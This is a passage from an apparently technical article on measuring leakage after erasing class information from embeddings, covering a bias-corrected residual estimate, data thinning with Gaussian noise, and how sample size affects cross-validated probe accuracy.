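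We can still calculate the size of the residual without a probe. The squared length of $\hat\delta$ is about $D^2 + e$, where $D$ is the length of the true difference and $e = 4d/n$ for balanced classes. Subtracting $e$ gives an estimate of $D^2$, and the earlier formula then gives the residual. This method uses every example, but the formula for $e$ assumes that the examples are independent. It would have given too small a value for the face images, which include many photographs of each person. The estimate also doesn't measure nonlinear leakage.

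Data thinning, also called data fission, splits each vector instead of splitting the collection. Suppose that within each class the vectors are Gaussian with a known covariance $\Sigma$. For every vector $x$, draw random noise $z$ with the same covariance and form two copies:

$$x^{(1)} = x + z, \qquad x^{(2)} = x - z$$

The covariance between the copies is $\Sigma - \Sigma = 0$, so they are independent within a class. The analyst can fit the eraser on the first copies and train the probe on the second copies of the same patients. All 170 rare patients outside the test fold then contribute to both steps.

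Thinning doesn't create information. Each copy has twice the variance of the original, so a class average computed from it is as uncertain as one computed from half as many patients. But thinning avoids dividing a handful of patients into even smaller groups, one of which might by chance contain all the unusual cases.

Thinning also requires the right $\Sigma$. If the analyst gets it wrong, the copies are correlated, and the double dipping returns without any visible sign. With 768 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about 295,000 separate entries, far too many to estimate from 170 patients, so the analyst would have to assume that the common and rare groups have the same $\Sigma$. Several images of one person need matching noise, or the first copy of one image will be correlated with the second copy of another. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian, so copies with zero covariance may still be related in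 ways that a neural network could detect. The probe also learns from noisier vectors than an attacker would see, which makes it weaker.

With very large samples, these precautions may be unnecessary for linear leakage. Statisticians sometimes justify reusing data by showing that the fitted model is too simple for overfitting to matter, though Chernozhukov and colleagues consider the usual conditions for this unsuitable when the number of variables grows with the sample. For an eraser of class averages, the effect of reuse depends on the ratio $d/n$. With 768 dimensions and 10 million independent examples, the best fresh linear probe would reach about 50.3%, and a probe cross-validated on the eraser's own sample would score about 49.3%. With 10,000 examples, these figures would be 61% and 29%.
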